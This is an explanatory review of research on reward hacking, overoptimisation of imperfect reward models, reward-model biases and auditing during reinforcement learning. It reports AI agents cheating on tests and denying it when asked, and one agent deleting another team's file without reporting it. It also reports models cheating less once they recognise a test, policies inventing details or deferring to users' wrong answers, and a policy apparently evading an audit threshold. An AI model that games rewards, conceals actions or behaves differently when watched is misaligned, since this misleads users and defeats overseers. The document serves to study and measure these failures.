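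The same reasoning predicts that the reward itself grows by κησ per batch. The reward rises quickly while attempts still differ in quality, then levels off. Reflection AI fitted κη on a single training run, and the predicted gains correlated with the actual gains at 0.79 across 318 runs. The calculation also predicted how far misbehaviour would fall after the developers changed the reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait is any property of a model's behaviour whose frequency researchers can follow during training, such as cheating or reasoning about the grader. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several kinds of reinforcement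 learning. They hope that developers who can identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait can remove the cause.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a simplified mathematical model, arrived at the same hypothesis. The hypothesis relies on transfer between tasks. In Puria's summary of the idea (*Puria's Shortform*, 2026), a high reward strengthens both an action and the motivation behind it, and the motivation carries over to similar tasks.

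As a rough calculation, suppose a policy can succeed in each environment either with a local method that works only there or by reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards. Each local method starts with 100 times the weight of reward-seeking. Both earn the same reward, and each training batch in which a strategy succeeds multiplies its weight by 1.01. The developer can run 1,000 batches, divided equally among the environments. Each local method gains weight only from its own environment's batches, while reward-seeking gains weight from all 1,000.

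| Environments | Batches for each local method | Final weight of reward-seeking relative to the local method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 77 |
| 100 | 10 | 190 |

*Physics of RL* found that enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was very unlikely at the start. The boundary between where it dominated and where it didn't was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability meant multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

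This calculation leaves out the motivation to do what the user wants, which also works in many environments and competes with reward-seeking. If that motivation starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking, transfers just as well and earns the same reward, it stays 100 times as common however varied the training is. Reward-seeking gains on it only where the grader rewards something the user didn't want. If reward-seeking alone succeeded in a tenth of the 1,000 batches and both succeeded in the rest, reward-seeking would grow relative to the other motivation by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or 2.7, and still be 37 times less common. The danger from variety therefore depends heavily on how often the graders are wrong and how common each motivation is at the start.

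Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers may be able to help a model with aligned motivations earn just as much reward. For example, they could tell the model during training that exploiting a flawed test is allowed, so that exploiting it counts as following instructions. Puria warns that this might instead strengthen reward-seeking and only confine it to certain environments.

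### What would count against the prediction

The direct test is to train copies of one model with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments, then measure their grader gaps on new tasks. If the gap stayed flat or shrank as the number of environments grew, the prediction would be wrong for that kind of training. The graders would have to be equally accurate in every training run, because environments with worse tests could widen the gap even if variety had no effect.

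The prediction would also lose support if varied training strengthened the motivation to serve users more than it strengthened reward-seeking. The grader gap would then move in the users' favour, even though training had selected a general strategy, which the framework expects. It would be a more basic failure if the measured pressures predicted the wrong changes in how common each trait is.

Neither the o3 nor the Olmo results are conclusive. The later o3 checkpoints had received more training than the earlier ones, so the amount of training, rather than its variety, could explain their larger gaps. The Olmo project compared one model before and after reinforcement learning, and its null result would fit the prediction if that training was too narrow or too short for reward-seeking to spread.

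## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward

A policy can exploit an imperfect reward without seeking reward. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question and a program keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The language model has learned nothing about its grader, but the program favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good. With enough selection or training, the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

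### The gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using people would have required a huge number of judgements, so they instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons made by this "gold" model. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

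They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone, but it still changes which answers come out, and a formula gives the resulting KL divergence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

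best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a reflects how much the optimisation helps at first, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors undo the benefit. The table gives values of the best-of-n curve for a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
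| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and falls to zero at d = a/b = 4, where choosing the highest-scoring of 24 million answers would be no better than taking the first.

The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gradually. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. The curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

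Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different curve shapes rather than deriving them from a theory. The best evidence for the best-of-n formula comes from testing its predictions for up to 60,000 answers, after they had chosen it using data for up to 1,000.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain, partly because some changes to a policy have nothing to do with the reward. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers instead plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

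### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. The expected gain in quality is then:

gain in quality = gain in proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise variance is a quarter of the quality variance, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.8 points of quality. More noise would make this gain smaller but still positive, so quality would keep rising with the proxy score.

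Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn to score length highly. The policy then writes longer answers than any in the data, beyond the point where extra length helps.

A capable policy might also manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. Their experiment also leaves out human mistakes, because they treated the gold model as correct by definition.

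### Later tests of the curves

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, such as the one by Rafailov and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

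Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7, so allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 doesn't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 12%.

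They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Returns therefore clearly diminish, but these results hardly distinguish the two curves. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √(log M).

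The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. Its ceiling also levels off, so the theory doesn't predict how far quality will fall if a developer keeps optimising. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human judgements or by training a policy.

In some recent training runs, quality has levelled off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small policies from the Qwen and Llama families against proxies from both families. Their gold score was the average from two larger reward models. They measured how much of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold score:

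unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the unbacked share averaged between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and proxy. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept climbing, so a developer watching only the proxy score would have seen steady progress.

### KL penalties

Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the KL penalty. When they weakened the penalty to a fifth of its usual strength, the gold score ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak. With penalties two and ten times the usual strength, the drop was at most 0.007.

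A KL penalty may prevent a collapse without making the optimisation more efficient. Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

To choose the right strength, a developer would need to know roughly where the gold score peaks, but the gold score is only available in experiments. A limit on KL divergence also can't rule out a small change to the policy that exploits the reward model very effectively.

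Another option is to collect new human judgements of the policy's latest answers during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds would add b × d × log k to the final gold score. In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single reward model leaves no gain at d = 7.4, while four rounds would give a gain of about 5.1. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which repeated rounds reduced overoptimisation, but by less each time.

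### Larger reward models and ensembles

Making the proxy larger reduced b in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making the policy larger had little effect on overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

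More data also helped in Wang and colleagues' experiment. When a proxy picked the best of 64 answers, the unbacked share fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

A developer can also combine several reward models into an ensemble and use their average or lowest score. An answer that fools one model may not fool the others. If k models have errors of equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging them leaves this fraction of the error variance:

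ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors leaves 20% of the error variance of a single model. If the correlation is 0.5, 60% remains, and even an unlimited number of models would leave 50%. Two studies cited by Wang and colleagues found that reward models built from the same pretrained model tend to make correlated errors. Training five copies of one model on the same comparisons may therefore add little protection.

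Wang and colleagues trained a policy on an ensemble of one Qwen proxy and one Llama proxy, which had different pretraining, using the lower of the two scores as the reward. The unbacked share was 22%, compared with 41% for the Qwen proxy alone, and the gold score was slightly higher. However, two separate language models acting as judges preferred the ensemble-trained policy's answers to the starting model's only 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the policy trained on one proxy. The answers had also grown from 424 tokens to 728. Whether the ensemble helped depends on whether the gold score or the judges measure quality better, and there were only two training runs.

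### Removing one bias can feed another

If a reward model overrates long answers, the obvious repair is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can push the policy towards a different fault. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models, changing the reward to:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

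The table shows averages over four training runs of 600 steps at each of three values of λ. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model has to answer in its own words.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
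| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, and the multiple-choice results showed no problem. But the model became more confident about factual questions while getting more of them wrong. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to overlapping biases. Expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly, so a policy that has to save words can drop its caveats and gain reward for both brevity and confidence. The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, since confidence rose by only four percentage points while accuracy fell by fifteen. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29%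 to 52%.

Other experiments found problems with length corrections. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a length penalty cut answers to 152 tokens, but the judges then preferred them to the starting model's only 60% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length didn't eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

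### Why a benchmark can miss the problem

Developers often test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

Their proof uses a simple case in which the reward model adds together an answer's length, confidence and quality. The repair removes length from the sum. For a policy trained with a KL penalty of strength β, the repair then changes the average of any other feature by:

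change = −(covariance of length with that feature) / β

The covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers, and it may be different in the test set. Suppose length is unrelated to confidence and quality in the test set, so the repair looks harmless there. The table shows what could happen to three starting policies, with β = 1 and every feature scaled to a variance of 1.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
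|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The repair works for the policy in the top row. In the middle row it replaces one bias with another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In the bottom row it removes something useful, because this policy's longer answers were better. The reward model and its test results are the same in all three cases.

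Developers can tell the cases apart by optimising a policy against the repaired reward, then measuring the quality of its answers and several other biases in them. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. They reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases and found too little reported about any of them to establish that it worked. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of the methods, and for two of those five the drop appeared in Lamparth and colleagues' own retests.

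One retest adjusted scores to remove their relationship with length. Across five reward models, this cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, four of the models now favoured shorter answers. For three of the four, the new bias was stronger than the old one. A policy might also shift to a bias that nobody is measuring, which even the recommended test would miss.

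### What different reward models pay for

Wang and colleagues borrow the idea of rent-seeking from economics, where it means a firm profiting from a regulator's rules without producing anything of value. In their analogy, the policy is the firm, the proxy is the regulator, and the rent is the part of an answer's proxy score that the gold score doesn't support.

To see what the policies had learned, the researchers asked them 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", and 300 real factual questions.

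| Policy | Trained against | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves real questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Nothing yet | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Nothing yet | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama proxy | 30% | 98% |

Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, so policies trained against it invented more. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, so policies trained against it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The researchers had trained both proxies on the same comparisons and matched their accuracy on new comparisons at 79.8%. A proxy's accuracy is therefore little help in predicting which faults a policy will acquire.

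Proxies rated answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but policies were no better at exploiting a proxy from their own family. The proxies failed to penalise flattery, in which a policy agrees with a user's wrong suggestion, but they didn't reward it either, and flattery barely changed during training.

### Frequent small fines beat rare large ones

Wang and colleagues then tested whether occasional checks would discourage exploitation. During training, they audited each answer with probability p. An answer that escaped the audit received its proxy score as usual. An audited answer received:

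reward = gold score − F × (rent above a tolerated level)

F sets the size of the fine. The researchers kept p × F equal to 1, so the average fine was the same however often they audited. For example, an answer with 0.5 too much rent would lose 25 points in 2% of cases, or 2.5 points in 20% of cases. The average loss is 0.5 either way, so a simple economic model of crime predicts that both policies deter equally well.

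They ran this experiment with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy. Because the audits brought the gold score into training, they evaluated the results by how often the two judge models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's.

| Answers audited | F | Judges prefer the trained policy | Unbacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
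| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5%, without fines | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 8.2%, chosen by a rule | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |

Frequent small fines worked better. Each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the judges' preference by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Most of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%, and quadrupling it to 20% added only half a point. Auditing 5% of answers helped much less without fines, so the fines mattered more than the extra information from the gold score.

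Rare, large fines probably did badly because they made training erratic. When only 2% of answers were audited, a few fined answers dominated some of the updates to the policy's weights.

The rule in the last row triggered an audit of an answer when the Qwen proxy scored it much higher than a Llama proxy did. The researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of the starting model's answers, but the share rose to 8.2% as the policy changed. Per audit, the rule was about as effective as random audits.

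A policy can also evade a fixed audit rule. Tax economists look for evasion by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below a threshold. Wang and colleagues applied this test and found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference narrowly includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion.

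The policies had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the auditor was another reward model. Auditing 5% of the roughly 307,000 answers in one training run would take about 15,000 checks. People could do that many, but they would also make mistakes that the policy could learn to exploit.

### How often current models cheat

Tests of released models usually count how often an agent cheats on a task, since outsiders can't access the reward used to train it. In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, on the news site TechRadar, that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat than others. The story is based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan.

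According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan's reward-hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. Each variant runs five times, and the test averages the share of runs with cheating across the scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The test therefore counts harmful shortcuts as cheating, as well as tampering with a score.

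The table combines Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with figures from news coverage, including InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
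| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

Reward hacking rates from different tests are hard to compare. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 earlier models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

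A low rate of cheating may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a deliberate temptation to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

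These results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Across a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although they had the same Gray Swan score. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had a flawed grader but wasn't designed to tempt it to cheat.

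## Testing a reward model for hidden preferences

Developers can test a reward model before using it to train a policy, which costs less than discovering its errors through training. They give it answers and compare the scores. Benchmarks measure how often it gives the best answer the highest score. Auditors look for features, such as length or flattery, that raise the score without making the answer better.

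### Benchmarks

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, appeared in 2024. It measured how often a model scored the better of two answers higher, so guessing would get 50%. One model with 70 billion parameters soon reached 95%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder, and the same model scored 76.5% on it. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from chatbot users. A typical prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest, so random guessing would score 25%. If its mistakes were independent, a reward model that beat each wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time (0.9³).

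The final score is the average over six subjects: factual accuracy, following precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties test uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one by more than the spread among the right answers. If "red" scores 5, "green" 4.5 and "brown" 2, the gap is 2.5 and the spread is 0.5, so the reward model passes.

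Skywork-V2-8B, the main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, had the highest score in the 2025 results, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. It still led the public ranking in March 2026, when about five points separated the top five. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-V2-8B's scores on two other benchmarks as 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench.

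Reward models now have little room to improve on RM-Bench. *Patterning in Practice* reports a score of 96.0% for the experimental version of the same Skywork model. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored only 42.1%, worse than guessing, on the benchmark's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Newer benchmarks test more specialised judgements. For example, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests judgements about long research reports.

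### Does a high score lead to a better policy?

In the first of two experiments, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The reward models' benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87.

Malik and colleagues then trained a policy by reinforcement learning against each of 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on a set of tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% raised that average to roughly 60, as long as they suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built from a different model than the policy. This happened even when both models descended from the same pretrained version of Llama. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their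 own model instead of using the reward model itself.

Other studies also found a weak connection. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench produced worse policies. One reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though misjudging two common answers can steer the whole training run and misjudging two that the policy would never write does no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights mistakes by how much they harm training. This usually predicted the policy's performance better than accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

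For graders that write out their reasoning, it helps to check the reasoning too. In *R-Align* (2026), the graders' accuracy on one dataset had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies, while a score that also accounted for whether their reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.95.

A high benchmark score doesn't rule out bias either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, including two that had once led the first RewardBench, for social biases and found that better models were not always less biased.

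### Scoring every one-word answer

A benchmark tests only the answers its designers chose. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, instead had ten leading open reward models score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for each model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one built on Google's Gemma 2.

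Two reward models from the same developer scored words very differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Fragments of computer code were near the bottom, and "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in its vocabulary.

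Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers that reward models learn from, because many of those answers are abusive. A reward model may then learn to give the words themselves lower scores.

The researchers also tested a question that asked for the worst thing ever. Some words, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well on both questions, so the scores were not simply reversed. When the question asked for the best thing, the reward models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. Annotators normally choose the better answer rather than the worse one, which could leave reward models less able to tell bad answers apart. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were.

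To compare the reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

On average, a reward model and the human ranking put about 65% of pairs in the same order (τ = 0.29), while two reward models did so for about 78% (τ = 0.55). The human ranking of more than 7,000 items placed "Universe" first and "Black people" about 203rd. The reward models ranked "Universe" 320th and "Black people" 6,591st on average.

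The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that were not given to the reward models. A one-word answer also lacks the context needed to judge whether a sensitive word is appropriate. The low scores for minority groups are still a clear warning, because the question was harmless.

### Values inherited from pretraining

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led to a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as success, freedom and ability) or communion (such as love, family and friendship). They put 54 versions of the question to ten reward models. When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On average,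 the top ten answers of a Gemma-based reward model included five communion words and no agency words.

The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any training on human preferences. To find the largest differences between the two families, the researchers needed a score that ignored words neither model would write. They used:

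score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama, respectively, give a word. A word that rises from 10% to 50% scores 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48. A junk token that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a much larger log ratio, 6.9, but its score is almost zero. In one comparison of chat versions of the two models, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" had the second-lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

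This doesn't prove that pretraining caused the reward models' preferences, since their developers might also have used different data. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two models' preferences was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. Changing the collection of comparisons made little difference, but the quantity mattered, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to mostly close the gap.

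Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two published reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, differed strikingly after more than 630,000, but their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a pretrained model is partly a choice of values. Their evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, so it is less clear how much these differences affect the scores of ordinary, longer answers.

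### Searching for biases automatically

Word lists can only reveal preferences that somebody thought to put on a list. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose the biases as well as test them. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, using 20 topics such as Python debugging, medical advice and conspiracy theories. The search works as follows:

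1. Language models write user prompts on a topic and answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers and proposes features that might explain the difference.
3. Another language model rewrites answers to add one feature while changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better.
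5. The search keeps the most promising features, asks a language model for four variations on each, and tests those too. It repeats this for several rounds.

The strength of the reward model's preference for a feature A is:

R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above zero but the judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The researchers checked the results with new prompts and three different rewriting models, in case one had accidentally changed something besides the feature.

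The search produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The oddest, a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, began with a typing error in one of the sampled answers.

| Round | Feature | Effect on reward | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
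| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that immediately dropped every unsuccessful idea would have missed the bias. The preference for extra spaces also appeared on most, but not all, topics that called for conversational answers in plain text.

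A more worrying bias was that the reward model favoured invented details in answers to questions about made-up events. For example, a user asks whether an update to the game Elden Ring secretly let PlayStation 5 players play with PC players. The original answer says it can't verify this, while the rewritten one adds an invented quotation from the game's developer. After finding that the reward model favoured such quotations, Wang and colleagues tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the score by 2.52 on average, though the judge preferred the answers containing them only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that people would choose the answer with invented details.

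*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a newer search of this kind. The search used 50 pairs of answers and identified six possible biases in another reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. The researchers then used these biases to create extra training data, which made reward models somewhat more robust.

### Testing the search with planted biases

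Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model's scores to see what their search might miss. They chose three features that a simple program can recognise: opening with a word such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. For each feature, they made two versions of the scores, one with a bonus for answers that had the feature and one with an equal penalty. The penalised version stood in for the judge. They added random noise to both versions to represent everything else that affects a score.

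They then checked whether the language model proposed the planted feature in step 2. It often did, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The feature's frequency in the sampled answers mattered more than the noise. The language model did best when many answers had the feature and many didn't, and it did poorly when nearly all or nearly none did. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

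This suggests that the search is unlikely to miss an obvious, widespread bias but could easily miss one that involves a rare feature. For example, none of the sampled answers about politics had triple spaces, and the search found that feature only after several rounds of variation. With the same total number of candidates, five rounds of variation found more biases, and stronger ones, than a single large round, though the researchers ran each version only once.

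### Five known biases in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took the opposite approach and measured five specific biases in each of five reward models. Three were Skywork models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was DeBERTa, an older, weaker model.

To test for a length bias, the researchers took school maths problems and compared a wrong answer with a short correct one and a long correct one. The wrong answers and the short correct ones averaged under 200 words, while the long correct ones averaged 477. A reward model with no length bias would score the short and long correct answers above the wrong one equally often. DeBERTa favoured the long version. Several newer models had the reverse bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, probably because their developers had tried to remove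 the usual preference for length.

To test whether reward models favour overconfidence, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher without the caveat than with it. When only the correct answer had the caveat, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

Moving the correct answer between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions changed the rate at which the reward models chose it by 2% to 28%.

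**Sycophancy.** The researchers took questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
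| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

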